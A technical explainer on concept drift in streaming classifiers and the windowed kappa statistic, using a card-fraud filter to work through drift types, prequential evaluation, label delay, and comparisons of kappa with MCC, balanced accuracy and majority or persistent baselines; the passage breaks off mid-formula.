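# Concept drift in data streams: what drift detectors and windowed kappa statistics show about the reliability of deployed classifiers

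## Classifiers on data streams and how their data change

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as spam and legitimate mail. Many classifiers work on a data stream, a sequence of examples that arrive one after another with no fixed end. The process that generates a stream seldom stays the same for years, so a model trained on past data can become inaccurate even if its code stays the same. Researchers call such a change in the data concept drift. Engineers look for it with drift detectors, algorithms that raise an alarm when a stream of numbers (often the model's errors) seems to have changed, and with running scores such as Cohen's kappa, which rescales accuracy so that zero means chance-level performance.

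Card fraud is a good running example because *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2017) describes in detail how such a system works, using the one run by an industrial partner as a model. A classifier estimates the probability that each authorised payment is fraudulent. Human investigators then contact the cardholders in the riskiest cases; in the experiments, they could check 100 cards a day. Frauds made up about 0.2% of the more than 75 million online transactions in the data. For simplicity, we treat the classifier as a filter that marks each transaction as fraudulent or legitimate.

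Before launch, the bank would test the filter on transactions kept out of training. Suppose it classifies 99.86% of them correctly. That figure estimates its accuracy on similar transactions, but transactions change over time. Shoppers buy more, and differently, during the holidays, and fraudsters keep inventing new schemes. *A Comprehensive Review of Machine Learning Advances on Data Change* (2024) warns that the usual way of building a test set can hide this problem. A random split puts transactions from every month into both the training and test sets, so the filter trains on some of December's transactions and is tested on the rest. After launch, it has to classify transactions from later months, which were not in its training data.

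Even a week's delay in training data can make a classifier worse. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues trained one classifier on the latest seven days of transactions and another on eight days that ended a week earlier. The first had more precise top alerts and ranked all transactions better, but it was only a benchmark, since no bank has all the labels that soon.

### What can change

X denotes the features of a transaction (the amount, the hour, the cardholder's average spending that month), and y denotes its label. At time t, the pair follows a joint distribution p_t(X, y), called the concept. Concept drift is any change in this distribution. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) uses the same definition. Because p(X, y) = p(X) p(y|X), drift must change the distribution of the inputs, the relation between input and label,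 or both.

Real drift is a change in p(y|X), so that the same transaction now has a different chance of being fraudulent. For example, thieves might start testing stolen card numbers with tiny donations to charity websites. A two-euro donation at three in the morning, previously harmless, would then be a warning sign, but a filter trained the year before would pass it.

Virtual drift is a change in p(X). For example, large purchases from unfamiliar shops become common in December. If the chance of fraud for any given purchase stays the same, the relation the filter learned still holds, but the filter's accuracy can fall because the stream now contains more of the kinds of purchase it tends to misclassify.

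Class-prior drift is a change in p(y), the frequency of each class. For example, after a shop leaks its customers' card numbers, fraud could rise from 0.2% to 0.6% of transactions, even though each fraudulent transaction looks just like those of the month before.

These categories overlap, as class-prior drift shows. Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels and Distribution Shifts*, classify it as virtual drift because they consider the decision boundary still valid. In one sense it is, since the filter still catches the same share of frauds. But by Bayes' rule, p(y|X) depends on p(y). If a transaction's features are 250 times as common among frauds as among legitimate payments, its probability of being fraudulent is about 33% when 0.2% of transactions are frauds and about 60% when 0.6% are. A filter that flags transactions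 more likely to be fraudulent than legitimate should have passed this one before the leak and should flag it afterwards, so the best boundary has moved.

The distinction between real and virtual drift seems to matter, although *Learning under Concept Drift* (2010), an older overview, drops it and argues that it makes no practical difference because p(y|X) depends on p(X|y). After a pure class-prior drift, a new threshold may be enough to repair the filter, whereas the charity scheme requires it to learn a new pattern. Cerqueira and colleagues also point out that a change in p(X) can be detected without labels, while a change in p(y|X) typically requires them.

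Drifts also differ in how they unfold. In an abrupt drift, one concept replaces another between one example and the next, as when the bank opens a new payment channel overnight. In a gradual drift, two concepts coexist for a while. For example, some gangs move to a new scheme while others still use the old one, and the new scheme's share grows until it replaces the old one. In an incremental drift, a single concept shifts through intermediate stages, as when the typical fraud shrinks from 200 euros to 20 over a year, passing through the amounts between. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in a review also titled *Learning under Concept Drift*, add recurring concepts, such as holiday shopping, for which the best response may be to bring back an old model.

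### Testing a model while it runs

A frozen model does not change after deployment, while an updating model keeps learning from the stream. For example, the classifier that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues describe retrains once a day, in the evening, when enough new labels have arrived. A frozen model's score is easier to interpret, because if it falls by more than chance would explain, the data have changed. If an updating model's score is steady, the data may have stayed the same, or they may have changed a lot and the model adapted.

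Updating also upsets the usual division between training data and test data, since every example is worth using for both. Prequential evaluation, or test-then-train, makes that possible by fixing the order:

1. A transaction arrives, and the model predicts its label from the features alone.
2. The true label arrives.
3. The evaluator compares label and prediction and adds the result to the running statistics.
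4. The model trains on the transaction, and the next one arrives.

Prequential evaluation tests the model on every example before the model learns from it. For a frozen model, the training step is omitted. The main alternative is a periodic holdout, which tests the model at intervals on a set of examples meant to represent the current concept. *Standardized Evaluation of Machine Learning Methods for Evolving Data Streams* (Haug, Tramountani and Kasneci, 2022) recommends a holdout only where both data and model are stable, because periodic tests can miss a short-lived concept entirely. Prequential evaluation is more common, but an average over the whole stream is too pessimistic because it includes the mistakes the model made at the start, when it had learned almost nothing.

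Haug and colleagues collected the accuracies that five papers reported for the same standard learner on the same data. On Covertype, a set of forest records, the accuracies ranged from 66.83% to 80.34%. They attribute this spread to differences in evaluation strategy and the unspecified behaviour of streams. It is a good reason not to compare stream accuracies across papers.

That learner was the Hoeffding tree, one of two that most stream experiments use. The other is naive Bayes, which keeps a count of each class and a summary of the feature values seen in it. It classifies an example by applying Bayes' rule as if the features were independent within each class. This is seldom true, but it means that an update only has to add to a few totals. Old and new examples have equal weight in those totals, so a model with a long history responds slowly to drift.

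The Hoeffding tree, which Pedro Domingos and Geoff Hulten introduced in 2000, is a decision tree that grows as data arrive. Each leaf collects statistics on the examples that reach it. The algorithm splits a leaf on its best feature once that feature scores higher than the second-best by more than √(R² ln(1/δ) / 2n), where n is the number of examples at the leaf, R is the range of the measure that ranks the features, and δ is the accepted risk of a wrong choice. Cerqueira and colleagues picked the Hoeffding tree for their tests because it is fast, although ensembles of such trees are more accurate.

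### Counting errors over a window

The running statistics start from a confusion matrix, a table that counts examples by true class and predicted class. For the fraud filter on 100,000 transactions it might look like this:

| True class | Marked fraudulent | Marked legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent (200) | 160 | 40 |
| Legitimate (99,800) | 100 | 99,700 |

The filter's accuracy, the share of its predictions that are correct, is 99.86%. A filter that never flagged anything would score 99.8%, so accuracy barely distinguishes a useful filter from a useless one. The other common measures each use part of the table. Recall is the share of frauds the filter catches (160 of 200, or 80%), specificity is the share of legitimate transactions it passes (99.9%), and precision is the share of its flags that are correct (160 of 260, or 62%).

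If the leak triples the number of frauds and nothing else changes, the filter catches 480 of 600, misses 120 and still raises about 100 false flags. Precision rises to 83%. Errors also rise, from 140 to 220 per 100,000, which could well set off an alarm on the error rate even though the filter tells the classes apart as well as before. Prati and de Faria prove in general that recall and specificity at a given moment do not depend on the class prior as long as p(X|y) stays the same, but that precision does, and so does accuracy unless recall and specificity are equal.

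To follow a stream, the evaluator has to discount old entries in the table. A sliding window counts only the most recent w examples, but the evaluator must store all w pairs of label and prediction so it can remove the oldest one at each step. A fading factor α, slightly below 1, avoids this storage. At each step the evaluator multiplies the whole table by α and adds the new example with weight 1 − α, so an example k steps old has weight (1 − α)α^k. With α = 0.99, the weight halves about every 69 steps.

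The evaluator has to choose how much past data to keep. If the errors are independent, the standard error of an accuracy p over w examples is √(p(1 − p)/w). For a model that is right 90% of the time, this is 3 percentage points at w = 100, so a real fall to 85% is hard to distinguish from chance variation. At w = 10,000 it is 0.3 points, but 100 examples after such a fall the windowed accuracy has dropped by only 0.05 points, because 99% of the window predates the change. A fading factor involves the same trade-off. Prati and de Faria show that α = 0.99 gives the same variance as a window of 199 examples. But 199 steps after an abrupt change, that window contains no examples of the old concept, while the faded estimate still gives them 13.5% of the weight.

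Error rates on real streams often vary more than the formula predicts, because errors come in clusters. Prati and de Faria ran a frozen classifier on Elec2, a widely used stream of electricity-market records, and found that the variance of the faded error rate was nine times what it would be if errors were independent. Some of the excess may come from real drift, which they did not separate out. On a stream of airline records, they estimated almost no excess variance.

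Rare classes make it even harder to choose a window size. If frauds arrive independently at a rate of 0.2%, the probability that a window of w transactions contains none is 0.998^w, which is 13.5% for w = 1,000. Recall in such a window is zero divided by zero, and software that reports it as 0 without warning shows a drop in recall that never happened. A window of about 2,300 transactions lowers the probability to under 1% but contains only four or five frauds on average. Measuring a recall of 80% with a standard error of 5 percentage points takes 64 frauds, or about 32,000 transactions. In practice, frauds do not arrive independently, because one stolen card often leads to several. In a simulation by Prati and de Faria, where a class made up 8% of a stream but came in bursts, 57.6% of windows of 60 examples contained none of it. The formula for independent arrivals gives less than 1%.

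### Labels that arrive late

Label delay, the time between a prediction and the arrival of the true label, complicates step 2 of the prequential procedure. For card fraud, the delay can be weeks. Investigators supply a few labels within days, and cardholders supply more when they check their statements and dispute charges. All other transactions are labeled legitimate by default, typically after about a month without a complaint.

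The larger of the two data sets that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues used holds 54 million transactions over ten months, roughly 180,000 a day. If labels arrive a week late, well over a million transactions are unlabelled at any moment, and a window of the latest 10,000 has almost no labels. The evaluator can use the latest labelled transactions instead, but the score then measures how the filter performed a week earlier, on the frauds of that time.

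A model that keeps updating also adapts more slowly when its labels arrive late. To create abrupt drifts, Dal Pozzolo and colleagues joined pairs of non-adjacent months of card transactions into ten short streams. They measured the share of the 100 cards checked each day that were truly fraudulent. Between the first month and the second, that share fell by 12.5% (in relative terms) for a classifier that learned only from delayed labels, and by 7.7% for one that also learned from the investigators' fresh labels.

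However, the filter itself selects which cards get labels early. Investigators call about the cards it ranked as most suspicious, so their reports give a prompt figure for precision but almost no information on the frauds it missed. Recall computed from those labels alone is near 100% however many frauds the filter misses. Prati and de Faria show that if the delay is unrelated to the model's decision or the true label, the measured score is merely out of date, but otherwise it is biased. They estimate the missing labels from the model's own probabilities, corrected against the labels that have arrived. This recovered the true recall in some of their real streams but only partly corrected precision and specificity.

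Much published work does not account for long delays in labeling. Most of the fraud-detection papers that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues reviewed assume that every label is available by the next day. The 2026 benchmark by Cerqueira and colleagues assumes that labels are available immediately, which they list among its limitations.

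## What the windowed kappa statistic measures

If 0.2% of transactions are fraudulent, a filter that never flags anything is correct 99.8% of the time, but its Cohen's kappa (κ) is zero. Jacob Cohen introduced kappa in 1960 to measure how well two judges agree, beyond chance, when sorting the same cases into categories. For a classifier, kappa measures the agreement between its predictions and the true labels. In 2010, Bifet and Frank's *Sentiment Knowledge Discovery in Twitter Streaming Data* proposed computing kappa over a sliding window to evaluate classifiers on streams with unbalanced classes whose proportions keep changing.

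### The formula

With p for accuracy and p_ran for the accuracy of chance, the formula is:

κ = (p − p_ran) / (1 − p_ran)

*Evaluation methods and decision theory for classification of streaming data* (Žliobaitė, Bifet and colleagues, 2014) describes "chance" as a random permutation of the classifier's own predictions. Shuffling the predictions among the examples keeps the number of predictions for each class the same, but removes any relation between a prediction and the example it is assigned to.

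Let r_i be the share of examples whose true class is i, and c_i the share of predictions that name class i. After the shuffle the two are independent, so an example belongs to class i and also receives the prediction i with probability r_i c_i. Adding up all k classes gives

p_ran = r_1 c_1 + r_2 c_2 + … + r_k c_k

In a confusion matrix, r_i is the total of row i divided by the number of examples, and c_i is the total of column i divided by the same number. Bifet and Frank work through this example:

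| True class | Predicted positive | Predicted negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 75 | 8 | 83 |
| Negative | 7 | 10 | 17 |
| Total | 82 | 18 | 100 |

Accuracy is (75 + 10)/100 = 0.85. Chance accuracy is 0.83 × 0.82 + 0.17 × 0.18 = 0.711. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.711)/(1 − 0.711) = 0.48. Shuffled predictions would make about 29 errors per hundred examples, and the classifier makes 15, which is 48% fewer. Kappa is 1 for a perfect classifier and negative for one that agrees with the labels less often than its own shuffled predictions do.

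For the fraud filter in the previous section, p_ran is 99.54% and κ is 0.69. The filter that never flags anything always makes the same prediction, so shuffling its predictions changes nothing. Its p therefore equals p_ran, and κ = 0.

Because p_ran depends on the predictions as well as the data, classifiers with equal accuracy can have very different kappas. In the earlier example of 83 positives and 17 negatives, a classifier that makes 15 errors has a κ of 0.18 if all the errors are negatives marked positive, and 0.61 if all are positives marked negative. Later variants set zero at the accuracy of a baseline that ignores the inputs, either always predicting the most common class (κ_m) or repeating the previous example's label (κ_per).

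### Updating kappa over a window

Bifet and Frank's method does not need the whole confusion matrix. For k classes the evaluator keeps k row totals, k column totals and a count of correct predictions, which makes 2k + 1 numbers. When an example arrives:

1. The evaluator adds the new pair of label and prediction to the window and removes the oldest pair.
2. The new pair raises one row total and one column total by 1, and also the count of correct predictions if label and prediction match. The old pair lowers its own totals in the same way.
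3. Accuracy is the count of correct predictions divided by w, p_ran is the sum of the products of matching row and column totals divided by w², and κ follows from the two.

Žliobaitė and colleagues use a network-intrusion benchmark with 23 classes, which requires 47 running totals instead of the 529 cells of the full matrix. The stored window takes far more memory than these totals. Bifet and Frank's window, for example, holds 1,000 pairs.

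Žliobaitė and colleagues use a fading factor instead. They suggest giving each new example a weight of 0.01 when there are two classes of about the same size (a fading factor of 0.99 in the notation of the previous section), and a smaller weight when there are more classes or one is rare. For the 23-class benchmark, they chose a weight of 0.00001 by looking at how smooth the estimates were. By the rule that equates a fading factor of 0.99 with a window of 199 examples, this corresponds to a window of about 200,000 examples in a stream of only 494,020, so the estimate responds very slowly to drift. Their published pseudocode also starts the accuracy estimate at zero, and this starting value still has 37% of the weight after 100,000 examples, so anyone who copies the method needs to correct for it.

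### How noisy it is

Cohen gave an approximate standard error for kappa over N examples:

SE(κ) = √(p(1 − p)/N) / (1 − p_ran)

The standard error of kappa over a window of N examples is approximately the standard error of accuracy divided by 1 − p_ran. For Bifet and Frank's matrix it is 1.24/√N, or about 0.04 for a window of 1,000 examples and 0.12 for a window of 100. If the classifier's long-run kappa is 0.48, then 95% of windows of 1,000 should give values between roughly 0.40 and 0.56, and 95% of windows of 100 should give values between roughly 0.24 and 0.72. The formula treats p_ran as known, although the evaluator estimates it from the same window. Accounting for this changes the standard error only slightly here, from 0.124 to 0.115 at 100 examples.

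Kappa is much noisier for the fraud filter. Its standard error is about 8.1/√N, so reducing it to 0.04 takes more than 40,000 transactions.

Žliobaitė and colleagues also give Cohen's test of whether kappa differs from zero. It divides κ by √(p_ran/(N(1 − p_ran))) and rejects a kappa of zero at the 5% level if the result exceeds 1.65. With the example's p_ran and N = 1,000, any kappa above 0.08 is significant. They point out that a significant kappa can still be too low for the application.

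These figures are for a single window of independent examples, but plots of windowed kappa show many overlapping windows. If the examples are independent, the accuracies of two windows that start h examples apart have a correlation of 1 − h/w, and kappa behaves in about the same way. With w = 1,000 and a point plotted every 100 examples, neighbouring points share 900 examples and have a correlation of 0.9. Eight or nine low points in a row may therefore reflect a single unlucky batch that is still in the window. A stream of 100,000 examples contains only 100 separate windows of this size. The difference in kappa between two separate windows has a standard error of 0.055, so a change must be at least about 0.11 to be significant at the 5% level. Even on a stable stream, comparing each window with the next will produce about five such changes in 99 comparisons.

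Dependence between examples adds more noise. For two classes, Žliobaitė and colleagues prove that errors are independent if the examples are, if the classifier errs equally often on both classes, or if the ratio of the two error rates has a particular value set by how strongly each class tends to repeat. Otherwise, runs of one class generally produce runs of errors. In Bifet and Frank's matrix, the classifier gets 10% of positives wrong but 41% of negatives, so errors will cluster during runs of negatives. If the variance were nine times what independence would give, as Prati and de Faria measured on Elec2, the standard error at 1,000 examples would rise from 0.04 to 0.12, and the window would be only as precise as about 110 independent examples.

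### What class-prior drift alone does to kappa

Suppose a frozen classifier recognises 90% of the examples of each class, and only the frequencies of the classes change. Its accuracy stays at 90% whatever the mix. When the larger class makes up 95% of the stream, the classifier predicts it for 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 5% = 86% of examples. Then p_ran is 0.95 × 0.86 + 0.05 × 0.14 = 0.824, and κ is (0.9 − 0.824)/(1 − 0.824) = 0.43. The same calculation for other mixes gives:

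| Share of the larger class | Accuracy | p_ran | κ | Precision on the smaller class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.500 | 0.80 | 90% |
| 80% | 0.90 | 0.644 | 0.72 | 69% |
| 95% | 0.90 | 0.824 | 0.43 | 32% |
| 99% | 0.90 | 0.884 | 0.14 | 8% |

Kappa can fall from 0.80 to 0.14 when the class proportions change, even if the classifier separates the classes as well as before. A loss of skill can produce the same values. On a stream with equal classes, a classifier that recognises only about 72% of each class has a kappa of 0.43. An engineer who sees only the kappa curve cannot tell a loss of skill from a change in class proportions.

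The change in class mix can also hide a real decline in the classifier's performance. If kappa is 0.43 with the 95% mix, and the classes then become equal while the classifier deteriorates until it recognises only 75% of each, kappa rises to 0.50.

The leak triples the number of frauds but does not change recall or specificity. Accuracy still falls from 99.86% to 99.78%, and kappa rises from 0.69 to 0.81.

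With two classes, the numerator of kappa makes the reason visible. If π is the share of one class, then

p − p_ran = 2π(1 − π) × (recall + specificity − 1)

The last factor depends only on how well the classifier separates the classes. π(1 − π) is largest when the classes are equal and shrinks towards zero as one of them disappears. The denominator, 1 − p_ran, also shrinks, but it cannot fall below the classifier's overall error rate, so κ goes to zero for any classifier that still wrongly flags some members of the larger class. The exception is a classifier that never does this, which with a recall of 90% keeps a kappa near 0.95 however rare the smaller class becomes.

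### When only one class is left in the window

Suppose all w examples in the window belong to class A, and the classifier predicts A for c of them. Its accuracy is c/w. The row share of A is 1 and every other row share is 0, so p_ran is also c/w and the numerator of kappa is 0. Kappa is therefore 0 if the classifier made at least one mistake, and undefined (0/0) if it made none.

When every example in a window has the same true label, kappa is 0 whether the classifier gets one example wrong or all of them, and undefined if it gets none wrong. Software that replaces the undefined value with 0 will plot what looks like a collapse in performance for a window with no errors.

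Bifet and Frank studied a stretch of Twitter messages in which the negative class had disappeared. Kappa fell to zero or below while accuracy still looked good, and they took this as very clear evidence that kappa is useful when class frequencies change. The fall shows that the stream changed, but it gives no information about the classifiers, since any classifier that made a mistake would have scored zero.

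This problem is common when one class is rare. By the earlier calculation, 13.5% of windows of 1,000 transactions contain no frauds. The example filter raises about one false flag per 1,000 legitimate transactions, so it makes no errors in roughly a third of those windows. Kappa is therefore undefined in about 5% of all windows and zero in another 9%, although neither the filter nor the frauds have changed.

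### The dispute over kappa

Bifet and Frank's main argument for kappa is that a measure for streams should compensate automatically for changes in the class distribution. Kappa does this for a classifier that always predicts the majority class, which scores zero whether that class makes up 60% or 99% of the stream, while its accuracy rises with the majority's share. But as the table above shows, kappa varies with the class distribution even when a classifier's skill is constant, which probably matters more to someone monitoring a deployed model.

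*Why Cohen's Kappa should be avoided as performance measure in classification* (Delgado and Tibau, 2019) reviews similar complaints from medicine and psychology, where researchers use kappa to compare judges. The "prevalence paradox" is that two judges can agree on almost every case and still get a low kappa if one category is very common. The "bias paradox" is that, for the same amount of agreement, kappa can be higher when the judges use the categories in different proportions. This happens in the example with 85% accuracy, where the classifier that marked 32 examples as negative, when only 17 were, has a kappa of 0.61, against 0.48 for the one that marked 18. That seems odd for two judges, but it is easier to defend for a classifier, since the one with the higher kappa found every negative.

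One proposed fix is PABAK, a kappa adjusted for prevalence and bias. With two classes it equals 2p − 1, where p is accuracy, so the fraud filter that never flags anything would score 0.996. Ordinary kappa would give that filter 0, which is the reason for using kappa instead of accuracy.

Delgado and Tibau prefer the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), the correlation between the true and predicted labels when both are coded as 0 and 1. Write TP and TN for the positives and negatives that the classifier gets right, FP for negatives marked positive and FN for positives marked negative. Then:

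MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP + FN)(TN + FN)(TP + FP)(TN + FP))

κ = 2(TP·TN − FP·FN) / ((TP + FN)(TN + FN) + (TP + FP)(TN + FP))

Kappa and MCC can both be calculated from two ratios, (TP·TN − FP·FN) / [(TP + FN)(TN + FN)] and (TP·TN − FP·FN) / [(TP + FP)(TN + FP)]. When the ratios are positive, kappa is their harmonic mean and MCC is their geometric mean. Kappa is therefore never further from zero than MCC, and the two are equal when FP = FN. Both are 0.48 for Bifet and Frank's matrix.

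Delgado and Tibau's strongest evidence against kappa is a set of cases in which it rises as the classifier gets worse. In one of them, the classifier labels one positive and one negative correctly, marks one negative as positive, and misses A positives. With A = 4, κ is −0.21 and MCC is −0.30. With A = 99, the classifier misses 99 of 100 positives, but κ rises to −0.02, close to the 0 expected from guessing, while MCC falls to −0.49.

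With two classes, adding errors cannot raise kappa while it is above zero. Adding errors of one kind, with the other three counts fixed, never increases the numerator of κ and always increases the denominator, so a positive kappa has to fall. Kappa is also below zero throughout the three-class example that Delgado and Tibau tabulate. The problem therefore matters less for monitoring, because a classifier with a negative kappa is doing worse than its own shuffled predictions, and an engineer who sees that should already be looking for the fault. However, a negative kappa that rises towards zero is no evidence of recovery.

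Chicco, Warrens and Jurman (2021), in *The Matthews Correlation Coefficient (MCC) is More Informative Than Cohen's Kappa*, also found that the serious disagreements between MCC and kappa are below zero. Among the matrices they computed, the largest gap when both values were positive was 0.11. Delgado and Tibau derive a maximum of about 0.13 for a classifier that makes only one kind of error. In one of Chicco and colleagues' most extreme cases, every example is positive and the classifier calls all of them negative. Kappa is 0, while they give an MCC of −1, which describes the result much better. But this is the one-class window again, where MCC's formula is 0/0 for every classifier, so the −1 comes from a convention for undefined cases. They also accept that users can avoid kappa's pitfalls by taking the class distributions into account.

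Switching to MCC would do little about class-prior drift. For the classifier that recognises 90% of each class, MCC is 0.80 when the classes are equal, 0.50 when one makes up 95% of the stream and 0.26 at 99%. It falls less than kappa does, but for the same reason. Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*, recommend MCC as a standard measure for all fields, but they make exceptions for data whose class frequencies are unrepresentative and for comparisons across data sets. The second exception covers comparisons between windows from different months of a drifting stream, which are in effect different data sets.

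Balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity, stays the same under pure class-prior drift. In *On the Dynamics of Classification Measures for Imbalanced and Streaming Data*, Brzezinski, Stefanowski and colleagues (2019) compared it with kappa, MCC and five other measures. They generated every possible confusion matrix for 160 examples at several class ratios, from 1:15 to 15:1, and counted how often each value of a measure occurred. The distributions of balanced accuracy and the G-mean, the geometric mean of recall and specificity, kept the same shape at every ratio, while kappa's changed considerably. The researchers concluded that balanced accuracy and the G-mean are more suitable for tracking classifiers on drifting, imbalanced streams.

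Brzezinski and colleagues also tested how often a drift detector raises false alarms when it monitors each measure. They ran a Hoeffding tree on artificial streams with no drift, computed the measures over windows of 100 examples and passed them to the Page–Hinkley test, which raises an alarm when a series strays too far from its running mean. They did 100 runs for each class ratio. Depending on the ratio, the false-alarm rate was 43% to 68% with kappa, 40% to 76% with MCC and 9% to 27% with balanced accuracy. They chose this stream generator because they knew the test tended to raise false alarms on it, so the differences between measures matter more than the rates themselves. Some of the difference probably comes from scale, because kappa's noise is accuracy's noise divided by 1 − p_ran and the test had the same default settings for every measure.

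Balanced accuracy also has a weakness, as the fraud filter shows. If the filter's specificity falls from 99.9% to 99% while recall stays at 80%, balanced accuracy barely changes, from 0.900 to 0.895. But false flags increase from 100 to about 1,000 per 100,000 transactions, precision falls from 62% to 14%, and most of the investigators' calls go to honest customers. Kappa falls from 0.69 to 0.23. Kappa's dependence on class frequency is an advantage here, because the harm done by a small loss of specificity depends on how rare fraud is. The same is true in the table of class mixes, where precision on the smaller class falls from 90% to 8% along with kappa.

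Kappa and balanced accuracy are closely related. When two classes are equally common, the formulas above reduce to κ = recall + specificity − 1, which is twice the balanced accuracy minus 1. Balanced accuracy is therefore a rescaled version of the kappa a model would get if its recall and specificity stayed the same but the classes were equally common. The choice between the two measures depends on which class mix is relevant. A bank that wants to know how useful the filter's flags are this week needs the current mix, while an engineer checking whether the filter still separates fraud from honest payments as well as it did at launch needs a fixed one.

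*Selecting a classification performance measure* (2024) argues more generally that no measure is best for every problem. It illustrates this with simulated data on which MCC, the error rate and the F-measure (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) each lead to a different optimal decision boundary.

For a two-class stream, the five running totals behind kappa determine the whole confusion matrix. In Bifet and Frank's example, the row and column totals for the positive class are 83 and 82, and there are 15 errors. Adding the two totals counts each true positive twice and each error once, so the number of true positives is (83 + 82 − 15)/2 = 75, and the other cells follow by subtraction. The evaluator can then compute recall, specificity and the class mix without extra memory, and a plot of all three next to kappa will usually show which of them changed. With more than two classes, the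 evaluator has to count the correct predictions separately for each class, which takes 3k totals instead of 2k + 1.

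## Kappa against stronger baselines: the majority class and the last label

Cohen's kappa compares a classifier with its own shuffled predictions, which are easy to beat. Predicting the most common class, or repeating the previous label, is often more accurate. For any baseline with accuracy p_b, the matching kappa is

κ_b = (p − p_b) / (1 − p_b) = 1 − (1 − p) / (1 − p_b)

Since 1 − p is the classifier's error rate and 1 − p_b is the baseline's, κ_b is the fraction by which the classifier reduces the baseline's error rate. Weather forecasters score their forecasts the same way, for example against the rule that tomorrow will be like today. Any classifier that makes mistakes has a lower kappa against a more accurate baseline.

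### The majority class

The majority-class classifier is correct as often as the most common class occurs, so its accuracy p_maj is the largest of the class shares r_i. It is never less accurate than the shuffled predictions. Each r_i is at most p_maj, and the prediction shares c_i add up to 1, so

p_ran = r_1 c_1 + … + r_k c_k ≤ p_maj (c_1 + … + c_k) = p_maj

The two are equal only if the classifier always predicts the most common class (or one of the classes tied for most common). Žliobaitė and colleagues also prove this inequality, but their proof assumes that every class except the largest has a share of at most 1/k. The inequality still holds when that assumption fails, as it can with three or more classes, for example with shares of 40%, 35% and 25%.

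A classifier can therefore have a positive κ and still lose to the majority class. Bifet, De Francisci Morales and colleagues (2015), in *Efficient Online Evaluation of Big Data Stream Classifiers*, give an example with 70 positives and 30 negatives. The classifier gets 40 of the positives and 25 of the negatives right, so it makes 35 errors. Shuffled predictions would make 52, which gives κ = 0.33. But always predicting "positive" makes only 30. They proposed majority kappa for such cases:

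κ_m = (p − p_maj) / (1 − p_maj)

Here it is −0.17.

Since p_maj depends only on the labels, κ_m ranks classifiers on the same window in the same order as accuracy. The two classifiers in the previous section had 85% accuracy and kappas of 0.18 and 0.61. Both have a κ_m of 0.12, because 83% of the examples were positive. MOA's *Classification*, a textbook chapter on stream classifiers, gives a κ_m of 0.40 for a third classifier with the same accuracy and labels, but only because it uses a majority share of 75%, although its own table gives 83%.

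With two classes, κ_m has a simple form. If the smaller class is the positive one, then

κ_m = (TP − FP) / (TP + FN)

κ_m is positive only if more than half of the classifier's flags are correct. The fraud filter catches 160 of 200 frauds and raises 100 false flags, so its κ_m is 0.30. With 250 false flags, its κ_m would be −0.45, lower than the 0 scored by a filter that never flags anything. Most banks would still prefer the filter with 250 false flags, because a missed fraud costs far more than a phone call to an honest customer. κ_m counts the two errors equally, so a negative value is a weak reason to switch off a classifier that detects rare events.

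κ_m also reacts more strongly than κ to class-prior drift. For the classifier that recognises 90% of each class, whatever the mix:

| Share of the larger class | κ | κ_m |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 80% | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| 95% | 0.43 | −1.00 |
| 99% | 0.14 | −9.00 |

κ_m has no lower limit, so a few windows with almost no examples of the smaller class can dominate its average over a stream. If a window contains only one class, the denominator of κ_m is zero, and it is best to plot a gap there, as Prati and de Faria do for measures of a class with no verified examples.

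### When the majority changes

In a stream, a majority-class classifier has to learn from past labels which class is most common. In 2015, Bifet and colleagues ran one with a memory of 1,000 labels on the Elec2 electricity stream. Its κ was above zero in some periods, even though it used no features.

An example shows why. Suppose class A makes up 70% of a stream up to some point and 30% afterwards, and a classifier predicts the most common class among the last 100 labels. It goes on predicting A for about 50 examples after the change and then switches to B. Consider a window of 1,000 examples that ends 500 examples after the change:

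1. In the first half, the classifier predicts A every time and gets about 350 of 500 right.
2. In the next 50 examples, it still predicts A and gets about 15 right.
3. In the last 450, it predicts B and gets about 315 right.

The classifier's accuracy is 68%. The window contains equal numbers of A and B, so p_ran is 50% and κ is 0.36. κ is positive because shuffling the predictions moves some predictions of A into the half where A is rare, and there they are wrong more often. Within either half alone, κ would be about zero. With a memory of 1,000 labels, the effect is weaker and κ peaks at about 0.09.

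In the example, p_maj also depends on how it is defined. It is 50% if it means the share of the window's most common class, which is known only in hindsight, and 68% if it means the accuracy of the moving majority-class classifier. A model with 60% accuracy therefore has a κ_m of 0.20 by the first definition and −0.25 by the second. The proof that p_maj is at least p_ran applies only to the first definition. Just after a switch, the moving classifier is wrong more often than right, and κ_m measured against it can be higher than κ.

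A shorter memory helps the moving classifier here because it lets the classifier adapt to the switch sooner. With a memory of one label, it becomes the persistent classifier, which always predicts the previous example's label.

### Repeating the last label

The persistent classifier's accuracy, p_per, is the share of examples that have the same label as the example before. With two classes, let π be the share of the minority class and q the probability that the example after a minority example is also a minority example. The classifier makes an error whenever the label changes. Changes from minority to majority occur at a rate of π(1 − q). In a stable stream, changes in the other direction are equally common, because the label has to change back before it can change away again. Therefore

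p_per = 1 − 2π(1 − q)

The majority-class classifier's error rate is π, the minority class's share of the stream. The persistent classifier's error rate is 2π(1 − q), where q is the probability that a minority label is followed by another minority label. The persistent classifier therefore does better when 2π(1 − q) < π, which means q > 1/2. Because π cancels out, this threshold is the same whether the minority class makes up 40% of the stream or 0.2%.

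Bifet, Read and colleagues derived this condition and checked it on recorded streams in *Pitfalls in Benchmarking Data Stream Classification and How to Avoid Them* (2013). In a set of airline records, the smaller class made up 45% of examples, and 53% of those were followed by another of the same class. The formula gives the persistent classifier an accuracy of p_per = 0.58, against 0.55 for the majority class. In a set of ozone records, 3% of days had high ozone, and only 11% of those were followed by another. The persistent classifier is right about 95% of the time on these records, compared with 97% for the majority class.

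For any number of classes, Žliobaitė and colleagues give the condition

P(1,1) + P(2,2) + … + P(k,k) > P(M)

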